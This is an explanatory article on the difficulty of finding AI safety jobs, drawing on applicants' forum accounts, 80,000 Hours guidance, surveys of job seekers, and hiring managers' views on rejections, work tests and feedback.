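# Job seekers' accounts of how hard it is to get an AI safety job

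## What were people told about AI safety jobs before they applied?

AI safety work aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI, above all the risk of catastrophe. The field is young and small. The number of people working in it full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that urges people to work on such problems.

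Many people who work in AI safety are not scientists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of recent writing on hiring in the field, sorts the jobs into technical research, policy, generalist work, grantmaking and leadership. Technical researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to control them. Policy staff advise governments, lobby, or write the internal rules of AI companies. Generalists handle contracts, payroll, events and recruitment, and some of them do "fieldbuilding", which means drawing new people into AI safety and training them. Grantmakers decide which projects get donors' money, and there are only a few dozen of them worldwide.

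The employers include AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits, many of them small. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and appears under that name in older posts.

Many of the nonprofits grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Most of the accounts of failed job searches appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, and on LessWrong, whose readers overlap with the Forum's but are more interested in AI. People who hire often replied to these posts. "EA jobs" and "AI safety jobs" overlap, but an EA job may concern animal welfare or malaria, and an AI safety job may be at a company or ministry with no tie to the movement.

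80,000 Hours is one of the main organisations involved. It advises people one to one, headhunts for employers and runs a widely used job board. It had 50 staff, according to a recruitment notice (80,000 Hours, 2026). The board lists over three thousand new jobs a year, according to *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* (80,000 Hours, 2026). It has never covered only AI, but its focus on AI has increased. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the board's manager apologised to the readers and organisations for whom the change was bad news. The board doesn't list every opening, and 80,000 Hours warns that it may under-represent posts at new organisations and those outside the US and UK.

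### Hiring rounds and fellowships

A hiring round is one organisation's process for filling a post, starting with an advertisement and an application form. In the comments on Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), an EA Forum thread, a manager who had run five rounds at 80,000 Hours said the rounds had 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants.

People who get past the application form usually do a work test, a sample task they complete at home, sometimes for pay, and then have interviews. For some jobs, the candidate then works alongside staff on a trial basis for a day or two, or in rare cases for months, before any offer. The order varies, and some employers skip or repeat a stage.

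*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous post, records the stage reached and the hours spent for every application. The people who come closest to getting a job tend to spend the most time applying. Two applications to a research centre in Cambridge ended at the application form, after two and three hours. An application to be a research analyst at Open Philanthropy ended at a work test after 22 hours, and one for a scholars' programme in Oxford, which had two work tests, took 50 hours. Two others reached a trial and took 32 hours each, but neither led to an offer.

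A fellowship is a temporary training or research placement, often a few months long, with no promise of a job at the end. From outside, the selection can look much like hiring. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet it forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. If both estimates are right, that is about twice the number of people who worked in the whole field in 2025.

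Fellows' outcomes after the programmes are less clear. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is a prestigious programme and may place its people better than most. Nearly all fellowship places are also for research. According to 80,000 Hours, the fieldbuilding organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 300 fellows will train for other kinds of work in 2026.

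### "Talent gaps", 2015 to 2018

The early EA movement focused mostly on money. Its founders had asked how to give it away well, and its most distinctive career advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that this emphasis had become one of the movement's more serious mistakes. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he called a cause "talent-constrained" with respect to a skill if one more paid worker with that skill would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. For example, if a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year, the field is short of safety researchers in this sense if one more would advance it much further than a $100,000 donation.

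AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Two university institutes had just raised large grants and might not fill all their positions. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought necessary to cover the remaining good proposals. Todd wrote that other wealthy funders were willing to pay for researchers but "don't think there's enough talent in the pool". He thought higher salaries would do little, because the skills took years to acquire and few people wanted to do the research. He also mentioned that some funders doubted whether the research could make progress at all. He still listed AI risk researchers, and managers and operations staff for safety institutes, among the people in demand, and advised more people to leave earning to give and do the work themselves.

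"We need more people" can mean two things here, and much of the later trouble comes from confusing them. It can mean that the problem needs more work, so an extra capable person would do a lot of good. Todd's definition has this sense and does not address how many vacancies exist. It can also mean that organisations have posts and money but cannot find anyone to hire. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Talent vs. funding constraints*, explains the term with the example of an organisation with ten staff and $5 million a year that has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable.

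A problem can badly need more workers even when no organisation has room for them, because someone has to pay, train and manage each new person. The number of newcomers that organisations can take on at a given time is their absorption capacity. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, made a similar distinction in Ball's thread, writing that the problems are talent-constrained even if the movement is not. Early in 2026 an EA Forum user named Nicolae asked, in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, why excellent candidates still could not find jobs. Barnes replied that a need for more people on neglected issues does not mean that organisations have the management capacity to absorb them.

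That position is coherent, but a reader in 2015 would have had trouble working it out. Todd's definition was about the value of extra work, while the AI safety example opened with institutes that might fail to fill their positions, so it was natural for readers to expect vacancies.

80,000 Hours came to think so too, or nearly. In November 2018 it published 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a list of nine misconceptions for which it took part of the blame. Fields are short of specific skills, the article argued, and hardly ever of "talent" in general. For AI it named four kinds of people:

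- machine learning researchers who understand safety and can do field-defining work
- operations staff able to run a small nonprofit or an academic institute
- strategy and policy researchers who can find the right questions in a field that has no settled framework yet
- policy experts with the standing to take influential government jobs

None of these entries describes someone who is only bright and willing. Roles with narrower requirements are harder to fill, so a talent gap may itself be a sign that most people cannot easily help.

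80,000 Hours also estimated that a typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3% to 30%. Even that range generously assumes that keenness turns straight into offers. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were already drawing so many good applicants that employers could not tell the top ones apart. 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep a backup plan and probably not to quit their jobs. But it also saw people rule themselves out too early, and said it did not know whether to encourage more applications or fewer.

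### The 2019 post

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* appeared three months later and became the precedent for the accounts that followed. Its author went through 20 application processes in twelve months without getting an offer. Seventeen ended in rejection or silence, and the author abandoned the other three, one of them over visa problems. Only four of the 20 processes paid anything. The hours listed for the applications add up to just under 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the author guessed that searching for openings and choosing between them would roughly double that.

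The author had a strong CV, with a rank of 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and eight peer-reviewed publications. The author knew several people with similar records who had each applied for at least five EA positions and failed every time.

The post concerned EA jobs in general. The applications were for work on the long-term future, movement building and grantmaking, and only a few involved AI, such as a project manager job with an AI governance group in Oxford. The post also describes only one person's year. Another applicant replied with figures from 2018, which included at least 101 hours on specific applications. That search ended with a place on the same Oxford scholars' programme that had rejected the author after the author had put in 50 hours.

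The post probably spread because it described how the recruiting message sounded to an applicant. The author conceded that nobody had actually said this, but after 20 applications the message came across as "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The author wrote that they would have chosen applications more carefully and looked sooner for other ways to be useful if they had known how competitive the jobs were. 80,000 Hours had published that warning, but only about nine months into the author's year of applying. Applicants from 2023 onwards, many of them in AI safety, reported the same difficulty.

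### Todd's revision and the current advice

In April 2019 80,000 Hours put a note at the top of the 2015 article saying that it might mislead anyone who read it without the later clarifications. Todd, by then the organisation's chief executive, returned to the subject in a podcast (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, 2020). Todd said that the movement had lacked money at first, around 2012. Large donors then arrived faster than people did, and for a while generally able junior people were scarce. By 2020 the movement was short of specialist skills and of the organisational capacity to find, train and manage newcomers. A new graduate with no particular training might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. Todd said they should probably stop using the phrase "talent constraints", since many of the problems 80,000 Hours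 highlighted were "not constrained by young generalists".

Todd's evidence was a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the mission. By Todd's recollection, the funder tried out 12 people for three to six months and hired five, although it had billions of dollars and could have paid for more. Todd took this to mean that people who could "hit the ground running" were still rare. A shortage of managers could also explain the numbers, and Todd, who did not claim to know Open Philanthropy's reasons, listed management and training capacity among the possible explanations.

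Todd was more optimistic about technical AI safety, saying that many groups had money to hire and that anyone good enough could usually get a job. Applicants can't easily check this, because the only sign that they are good enough is a job offer.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours was still writing that "we'll need more people across the board", as AI companies were growing faster than AI safety, and it named researchers, entrepreneurs, policy experts and podcasters. According to De Santis (2026), the organisation's headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter, drawing on a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and the service has helped to place just over 40 people since 2025.

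The warnings are now easier to find as well. *How to actually get a job*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, advises readers to "be prepared to face a lot of rejection" and cites a journalist who applied for 70 positions and got one serious offer. 80,000 Hours also tells applicants that even strong candidates might struggle to get hired. Forum users still argue over whether the overall message misleads people.

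The 2026 fieldbuilding guide from 80,000 Hours both encourages and cautions job seekers. 80,000 Hours writes that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Its example is IAPS, a policy institute whose three-month fellowship drew thousands of applications in one round. At the same time, IAPS was advertising for someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people.

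## What do rejected applicants report?

In *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), the pseudonymous Ávila counted 18 rejections from jobs and internships, 12 of them at EA organisations. Despite the title, Ávila was applying mostly in AI safety. Most of the rejections came in the first round. This surprised Ávila, whose CV had seemed very good for someone starting out and who had mostly chosen openings for beginners. There had been some warning, since CHAI, a research centre that takes interns, could accept only 20 of 600 applicants, and someone from the policy institute GovAI had said that applying was probably not even worth it.

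Ávila took full responsibility for the results. In June 2024, Ávila reported about nine more rejections since the original post, but also three acceptances. Counting the earlier rejections, that is roughly one acceptance for every nine rejections.

Alex Chalk did not get a single interview while trying to move into AI safety, according to *An AI Safety Career Switch Postmortem* (Chalk, 2026). Chalk had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and about five years' experience as a software developer, then took a Canadian master's degree that many people in AI policy had taken, planning to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. During the degree, Chalk wrote regular summaries of safety research for a senior official, and a summer placement gave access to the government's internal vacancies. Chalk applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy,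 and for any openings at organisations affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks. Chalk gave up after about a year.

Chalk thinks there were few such jobs in Canada, and that a candidate who had already worked in government was a safer choice. One application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance the applicant had worked on, and Chalk had no good answer. Chalk was puzzled because officials and PhD students had kept saying "you sound super-qualified". They may well have meant it, but they weren't comparing Chalk with other applicants.

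Other applicants got further but still didn't get a permanent job. A LessWrong user called Prometheus left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022, with a grant to spend a year learning to do safety research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and many more people took an interest in AI. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, Prometheus reported that rejection emails usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each job. Prometheus had found some temporary work at an underfunded organisation and sometimes reached the final interview at large AI companies. These near misses made it harder to decide whether to stop, because a job always seemed close.

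In November 2025, an anonymous applicant to EA and AI risk organisations reported on the EA Forum sending 15 applications, having seven interviews and spending 14 hours on work tests. No employer had given them feedback. Some took several weeks to review one stage, although they had advertised the job as an urgent need. The applicant had also followed the usual advice to network. Some organisations got in touch and held promising meetings, but then told the applicant to answer the same public advertisement as everyone else.

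### A late-career search that worked

Networking worked better for Jim, an urban planning consultant who was 57 when he decided to change careers. His *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is the most complete record of an AI safety job search. From late 2023 to the end of 2024, he spent about 740 hours on the career change. He spent only 11% of that time, roughly 80 hours, on job applications, and most of the rest on courses, podcasts, conferences and about 140 one-to-one conversations.

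Jim sent 24 applications in 2024 and another 27 in the first four months of 2025. In those four months he had eight interviews with five organisations and did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total. After 50 rejections, he became operations director at MATS in June 2025.

Jim wrote that he already had the skills he offered MATS before he thought of changing careers. Since then he had learned how the field worked and had done contract and volunteer work for people in it, which gave him three of his references. If he is right, he spent most of the search becoming known and very little of it getting better at operations. He was able to do this because he had part-time work, a supportive family and no deadline, and he called himself very privileged.

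### Working for free

Some applicants concluded that they should apply less. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025), Pauliina described prioritizing job and fellowship applications for about seven months, starting in March 2025. Pauliina gave no numbers, but wrote that entry-level people had almost no chance of getting "entry-level" positions. Pauliina planned instead to choose a risk, find people already working on it, and offer them specific help for free. Pauliina was then staying at the EA Hotel, which provides free or cheap board and lodging to people doing this kind of work.

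An employer can learn more about someone from watching them volunteer for some months than from any application form. A LessWrong user called plex, who had encouraged Pauliina to write the post, once handed over an organisation to a volunteer who had been helping competently. But Pauliina's advice was meant only for people with a financial safety net, and some readers stressed that many people lack one, such as those with dependants or large student loans. Another reader pointed out that unpaid initiative suits some careers better than others. Lobbying, for example, takes contacts and credentials, and an amateur can do harm.

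In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes trying to enter the field after becoming worried about AI in late 2025. Two career advisers confirmed that the field needed web designers, although Marais rarely saw such jobs advertised. The advisers recommended volunteering and a course. Over six months, Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website, took courses, went to conferences and treated paid work "like a side project". By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no contract.

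Several experienced people replied that they were in the same position. One of them, Cathy Bogaart, had more than 20 years in communications and had already worked for AI safety organisations. Bogaart had often heard that the field needed communications skills, but had not found this to be true. Karen Maria Alston asked whether the field was selecting people who could withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Alston's mentor was leaving because they had family obligations and needed an income.

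The difficulties continued into 2026, but the complaints changed somewhat. Ávila wrote about being rejected in crowded selection rounds. Chalk and Marais had trouble finding suitable openings at all, and Marais reported hardly any rejections.

### EA jobs in general

The next accounts come from people who applied for EA jobs across several causes. Some of those jobs may have been in AI safety, but the writers don't separate them from the rest.

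Siobhan Ball, who started the thread *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, had applied for about 25 jobs since January 2025, at large and small organisations. Every job had hundreds of applicants, usually 300 to 400, and one at Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200. Ball had worked at an EA organisation before and knew a woman with eight years at a leading one who was now competing with newcomers. Ball's main complaint was that searches lasting months were wasteful, because most of the jobs were in ordinary functions such as marketing and fundraising, and Ball thought many of the applicants could do them well enough.

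*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* (Güney, 2025) encourages people in this position. Many of them had always come top at school and university, and 20 rejections in a row shocked them. Güney argues that even 30 rejections are very weak evidence that someone can't do good through their career. One example is Brendan, a journalist who didn't find an EA job at first, worked elsewhere for three or four years while volunteering, and then became head of communications at an EA-connected organisation.

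Güney also claimed that people typically need 100 to 200 applications to get a job in any field. One reader called the numbers crazy and said that nobody can write that many good applications. Another reader, with more than nine years' work experience, objected that telling people to go away and gain experience doesn't help those who already have it. This reader also suspected that employers preferred younger people who had grown up in the movement, but admitted that this was only an impression.

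The most systematic evidence about how applicants feel is Julia Michaels's survey in *Thank You For Your Time* (2024), which also covered all causes. Michaels collected 91 responses in August and September 2023, then interviewed 19 of the respondents. Nearly half of the 91 were in the first ten years of their careers, and about a quarter were mid-career. Of the 84 who described how they felt about their search, 75 (89%) mentioned negative feelings such as stress and hopelessness. Ten mentioned neutral feelings and five mentioned positive ones. Some people mentioned more than one kind.

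Respondents most often mentioned the need to switch fields, which came up 19 times. Low confidence and similar personal problems had 15 mentions, competition had 13, and unreasonable demands during hiring had 10.

For many interviewees, lack of feedback was the biggest barrier. Those who got feedback when they asked seldom learned much from it, because employers mostly sent compliments. Several interviewees called the process a "black box", even where the organisation had published every step. Michaels says this is because the published steps cover what applicants will have to do but not how the employer will choose.

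The 89% covers only people who answered the survey, not everyone who applies. Michaels advertised the survey in two EA Slack groups, in a LinkedIn group run by 80,000 Hours, and on the Discord server of Successif, which helps professionals move into such careers. People who had found work and stopped looking had little reason to answer. The survey had no comparison group, and Michaels suspected that job hunting is hard on people outside EA too. Michaels regretted not asking about gender, ethnicity or nationality, and noted that the survey left out employers and funders.

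### What does it cost to apply?

One student recorded the hours spent applying to seven AI safety fellowships and published the record in December 2025. The applications took about 60 hours in total and led to three offers. The longest, to MATS, took 22 hours, including a work test, and was rejected. Another took three and a half hours and led to one of the offers.

Vasco Grilo, in a comment on Güney's post, suggested a test for whether an application is worth making. The benefit is the chance of an offer multiplied by what the offer would be worth to the applicant. The cost is the number of hours multiplied by the value of an hour. Suppose that someone has a 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000, and values their time at $20 an hour. The expected benefit is 1% of $20,000, or $200. If the first stage takes an hour, the applicant spends at least $20. All the stages together take 40 hours, which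 comes to $800. (Grilo's comment gives $400, because of a slip in the multiplication.)

Applying therefore seems worthwhile if it takes $20 of the applicant's time, but not if it takes $800. Most applicants spend only the $20, because they are rejected after the first hour. Suppose that 10% pass the first stage and all of them do the remaining 39 hours. The average applicant then spends 4.9 hours, worth $98, which is well under the application's expected value of $200. For those who pass, the chance of an offer rises to 10%, worth $2,000, with $780 of work left. With these numbers, applying is not worthwhile only if more than about 23% of applicants reach the long stages.

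Ten hours of work at the first stage would cost every applicant $200 and cancel the expected benefit, so Ávila asked employers to start with short forms and leave the long tasks until later.

Estimating the chance of an offer is the hard part. Grilo suggested that people who have never had an offer estimate it from the furthest stage they have reached. Someone who got to the final round in two out of 20 applications, with about five finalists each time, has roughly a 2% chance (one in ten times one in five). For someone like Chalk, who never got an interview, the method gives one divided by the number of applicants. Applicants often learn that number only from the rejection email, if at all.

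People who leave a job to search risk much more than a few evenings. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025) models this decision for Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-30s who has saved enough to live on for six months. If we ignore the fact that later benefits count for less, her search is worthwhile when:

*chance of an offer per application × applications per year × value of the new job > cost of searching for a year*

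The "value of the new job" is how much better it is for Alice than her present one, counting both her pay and the good she does. Six months of unsuccessful searching costs her $25,000, or $50,000 a year. Suppose she can apply for 24 jobs a year and the new job is worth $100,000 more to her in total than the old one. She then breaks even if each application has about a 2.1% chance of success, which gives her only about a 22% chance of finding a job within six months. So a search that will probably fail can still be a reasonable gamble for someone who cares a lot about the work.

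Some of the model's assumptions favor Alice. One is that she can go back to her old job if she fails. Another is that each application's outcome is independent of the others, though whatever put off one employer may well put off the next.

A gamble that makes sense for Alice may still be a waste for AI safety as a whole. If the number of jobs is fixed, one more applicant means one more failed search, and the field gains only a wider choice of candidates. How much that helps depends on how much better the best candidates are than the rest, which nobody has measured. Alice could also have given the $25,000 to an AI safety organisation.

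### Who writes these accounts?

Ávila posted while still waiting to hear from some employers, for fear of losing the motivation to write after getting a job. Other people who found work probably lost that motivation or never had it. Jim did write about his success, and Marius Hobbhahn, who applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 and later ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research, looked back on his applications in *Experiences and learnings from both sides*. But nobody has followed a whole group of applicants from start to finish, so we can't tell from these accounts what share of them eventually succeed.

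The writers also leave out details readers need. Ávila deleted the section on their background because it might have identified them. Chalk didn't count the applications. When an undergraduate posted *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, a commenter had to ask which programmes the student had applied to and how far each application got. Without such facts, outsiders can't tell a strong candidate who had bad luck from one who never had a chance. The applicants often can't tell either, since so few get feedback.

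Many of the rejections came from fellowships, internships and grants rather than jobs. Of the 14 applications Ávila named, one was for a full-time job, one was for a part-time job, two were for research grants, and most of the others were for fellowships or internships. Pauliina applied for both jobs and fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) confirms that fellowships, courses and projects have far more applicants than places. This is good evidence of a shortage of training places for beginners, but much weaker evidence about permanent jobs, where an employer may need an experienced manager rather than a promising student.

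## How do people who hire explain the rejections?

Marius Hobbhahn has both applied for AI safety jobs and hired for them. In 2022 he was doing a PhD in machine learning, had read a lot about AI safety and had heard that the field needed more researchers, so he expected to find a job easily. He chose five or six organisations, gave himself a 5% to 20% chance at each, and estimated a 50% chance of at least one offer. He reached the final stages at several of them but got no offers. He later started Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. By November 2023, when he published *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he had run several hiring rounds there and done 70 to 100 interviews that year.

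Hobbhahn's main explanation is that there are "way more good applicants than positions". He guessed that most tech companies working on AI safety get more than 100 applications per job, so even someone among the top five candidates will probably be rejected. (If the five were equally good, each would have a 20% chance.) Employers with so many applicants can also insist on people who are useful almost immediately, while companies in other industries expect to spend a few months training a new hire. Hobbhahn thought this was bad for the field and hoped more organisations would start up.

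He also thinks that employers mostly choose correctly. When he felt his own interviews had gone badly, he was usually rejected. He often knew the person who got the job instead, and could see at once that they were a better fit. As an interviewer, he found expertise harder to fake than he had expected. He doubts that anyone could pass for a good machine learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one.

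This is decent evidence that interviews catch weak candidates. It is weaker evidence that the person hired was the best available, because employers never find out how the people they turned down would have done in the job. Hobbhahn also got further than most applicants. Ávila, for example, rarely got past the first round.

Hobbhahn's main advice is to get good at the work and make the results public. He imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, which means working out what happens inside an AI model. Both have similar education and interesting ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Three months is short compared with about five years of education, but the employer can now inspect real work and see that the candidate finished it and still wants to do more. He advises against spending much time on coding puzzles or networking.

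Employers in late 2025 seemed to care more about contacts than this advice implies. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague who had worked with them, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They had too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they felt they couldn't risk a bad hire. MATS has an interest in this finding, since its programme gives people this kind of reference. But it fits the case of Jim, the urban planner, who got three of his references through contract and volunteer work.

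### Rejections without an interview

Hobbhahn originally wrote that a rejection without an interview basically means "You clearly aren't there yet", and that the applicant should probably build skills for six months before trying again. Neel Nanda, who selects and mentors researchers at MATS, replied that this seemed false. Nanda had screened many CVs and found the process "super noisy". Screeners easily give too much weight to credentials, and some applicants bury their most relevant experience.

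Nanda's MATS applicants do a ten-hour task, and he learns far more from it than from their CVs. He accepts many people whose CVs look mediocre and turns down many whose CVs look good. He suggested that people who keep failing at the first stage ask a friend, ideally one who has hired before, to look over their CV. Hobbhahn changed the sentence to "You might not be there yet" and added a note about Nanda's point.

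Other evidence also suggests that Nanda is right. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. One interviewee estimated that each CV gets 30 seconds. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

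Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, told a similar story in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum. An organisation once turned Richards down at the first stage because short answers in the application hadn't shown enough commitment to effective altruism, which Richards learned only a year later. By then Richards had been involved in the movement for nearly a decade, but hadn't realised the application needed to mention it.

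Ávila got a more direct explanation from Zack, who worked at XLab, a University of Chicago group that had rejected Ávila. Zack listed the most common reasons for rejecting people before an interview:

- no sign of US citizenship or a student visa
- answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT
- answers to the exercise that didn't make clear how they would help reduce global catastrophic risks
- doubt about whether the applicant shared XLab's mission

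Ávila reread their saved answers and was even more puzzled, because none of the four seemed to apply. Zack offered to email a few sentences of individual feedback, but Ávila wanted to stay anonymous and didn't accept at the time.

Ávila may have misjudged the answers, or may simply have lost to other strong applicants. Someone can avoid every mistake on Zack's list and still lose to others who avoided them too. Richards wrote that for most of the jobs Richards manages, more than 100 applicants look plausibly qualified at the first stage. An employer who can interview only 20 of them has to reject at least 80 who have done nothing obviously wrong.

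### Should people apply if they are unsure?

Bella, the manager who had run five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* that she wouldn't discourage people who doubt their fit from applying. She was replying to Ball, who had joked about telling them to save themselves the trouble. People are bad at judging their own fit, and Bella thought that women, people from ethnic minorities and certain personality types were especially likely to rule themselves out. With so many applicants, a warning could save everyone time, but it would also put off underconfident people who may be qualified.

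Bella had another reason not to make the advertisement stricter. The candidates who excited her most had good judgement, organisation and social skills, which are hard to describe in an advertisement. A stricter one would rely on job-specific skills, which are much easier to list, and might deter the people she most wanted. Ball answered that applicants may know best whether they are good enough, and that it wouldn't be her place as an employer to second-guess them.

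Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists in 2026, had the same difficulty with advertisements. A reader of Marais's post had said that organisations should at least ask for "highly skilled generalists" if that was what they needed. West listed several ways to do this and saw a problem with each. "Senior" in a job title puts off talented young people. "Apply if you can do X" mostly tests self-confidence, unless X is something people can check objectively. "Apply if you have done X" is easier to check, but it excludes anyone who hasn't done very similar work before. Asking trusted contacts for names works well, but then West never hires anyone those contacts don't know.

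One reader thought West's remarks about "senior" hinted at prejudice against older applicants. West denied any reluctance to hire them and said the problem was the word, which indicates both age and skill. Another reader, Mark Aiken, suggested that advertisements describe the tasks in more detail. Aiken might apply for an "HR manager" job at a growing organisation, but not if the advertisement mentioned setting pay and complying with employment law in several countries.

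West also disagreed with the common advice to write publicly. West thought candidates should show that they are already good at the work itself, which for most jobs has little to do with writing. This is close to Hobbhahn's advice, but it is harder for generalists to follow because a good recruiter, unlike a researcher who can publish code, has little to show a stranger. For recruiters, though, West thought writing about recruiting might be one of the better options.

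### Are long, open hiring rounds worth it?

Ball considered months-long searches wasteful and also questioned whether employers should advertise at all. For an ordinary communications job, she suggested taking 10 to 15 names from a directory of people looking for work in the movement, interviewing a handful and hiring one.

A hiring manager called Peter replied that a list of good people is useful, but that the people on it still need a lot of screening for any particular job. He also said that personal networks favour "people like us", whereas anyone can answer an advertisement. Ball said she meant professional networks, not friends, and that people with good reputations had usually earned them. But newcomers such as Marais lack a reputation within the movement, so Ball's method would probably have favoured experienced insiders over them.

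Lauren, from a careers organisation for animal advocates, argued that the largest cost is hiring the wrong person, which she put at three to five times the cost of a hiring round. At five times, skipping the round saves money unless it adds more than one bad hire in every five. At three times, the limit is one in three. Ball's estimate was 15% to 20%. Neither had data on how many bad hires each method produces, and the calculation leaves out the more common case of someone who is adequate but could have been better.

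Another of Ball's critics cited a survey that tried to measure that difference. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) asked 25 people at a meeting for organisations that build the EA movement how much money an organisation would need to receive to be as happy hiring its second choice as its first. The median answer was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff, and the means were about $89,000 and $455,000. These answers come from EA organisations in general, so they may not hold for AI safety employers.

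When Moss and Sleegers also asked about leaving the post empty, the mean answers were about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Respondents therefore thought that hiring the second choice instead of the first would lose about a third of the value of filling the post. One reader in Ball's thread pointed out that, taken literally, this means an employer would be as happy with the first choice working about two-thirds of the time as with the second choice working full time, for the same salary. The reader found this hard to believe for most jobs.

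The survey had only 25 respondents. Ball gave it little weight because he or she counted seven, which was the size of a smaller survey that Moss and Sleegers ran alongside it. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and two wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. Hindsight may also have inflated the numbers, because respondents had probably seen their first choices at work but had never managed their second choices.

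The reader who objected to the two-thirds comparison also doubted that employers can identify the best candidate. The SAT, the American university entrance test, is long and carefully designed, but measurement error alone can easily make two students' scores on one section differ by 40 points (on a scale from 200 to 800). Hiring rounds have fewer questions and more subjective marking. If an employer ran the same round five times and got three or four different winners, it would be odd to think that any one winner was far better than the runner-up.

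We can roughly estimate how much this matters. A participant in the recruiters' thread cited a correlation of 0.54 between work tests and later job performance, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is useless. Suppose 100 people take a test like this, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. On average, the top scorer will be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the runner-up about 2.15 and the person in tenth place about 1.3. Multiplying these scores by 0.54 gives an expected job performance of about 1.35, 1.16 and 0.70 standard deviations above the mean.

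So the winner's expected lead over the runner-up is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but the lead over tenth place is more than three times as large. The critic who cited the survey had similarly argued that an employer who skips the search may end up with their tenth choice or worse. Noise is a good reason not to agonise over the last two candidates, but it doesn't show that testing a large pool is pointless. Whether Ball's method works depends on how well the person from the directory would have done in the open round, which nobody seems to have measured.

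Employers use both public and private hiring rounds. Richards said that GiveWell wouldn't usually open a public round if it had a good chance of filling the post privately. For a new kind of job, though, it might advertise even with an internal candidate in mind, because it didn't yet know what a strong applicant looked like. Private rounds can take invited candidates just as long as public ones, so they mostly save the employer's time.

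### Feedback, work tests and a shared application

Ávila asked employers to let applicants opt in to about one sentence on the main reason for their rejection, "even if it's hurtful", at least in the later stages. Phil Zealley, who led recruiting at Open Philanthropy, agreed that the lack of feedback was one of its candidates' two main complaints, along with the length of the process. But Zealley said individual feedback would take a huge amount of staff time, so Open Philanthropy was trying to offer more general advice. GiveWell tells candidates from the start not to expect any evaluation. Richards thought that this, along with faster decisions and warmer emails, had helped reduce the number of bad reviews from applicants.

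Some kinds of feedback take less work. At least one organisation has sent feedback on common themes to everyone who left at the same stage, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*. This wouldn't tell Ávila why XLab said no, but it might tell applicants whether most people at their stage had failed on something fixable.

Ávila also wanted employers to publish statistics about the people they had accepted, such as the share with PhDs. One commenter objected that this might scare off good applicants without a PhD. Many employers, the commenter said, give a PhD no weight but hire many people who have one, because people who like independent research tend to do PhDs. Another commenter replied that the statistic could still be useful. If an employer hires one applicant in 50 overall but only one in 100 of those without a PhD, applicants without one learn that their chances are half what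 they thought, whatever the reason. The first commenter answered that this is misleading for people who already know they meet the listed requirements. Ávila accepted part of the objection and suggested that employers state what they really look for, such as a year of independent research.

Work tests are harder to fix, because the long ones are useful. Nanda's ten-hour task gives a chance to people who would have been rejected on their CVs, but every applicant has to spend ten hours on it. Ávila's proposal to start with a short form would save most of this time but bring back the noisy screening that Nanda complained about. Evan Vandermeer, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy, also defended long tests because he thought that, for some complicated jobs, employers might keep learning more from a test until it reached seven or eight hours. He accepted that employers should keep asking whether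 they could shorten their tests, and Zealley said that Open Philanthropy was using one test instead of two where it could.

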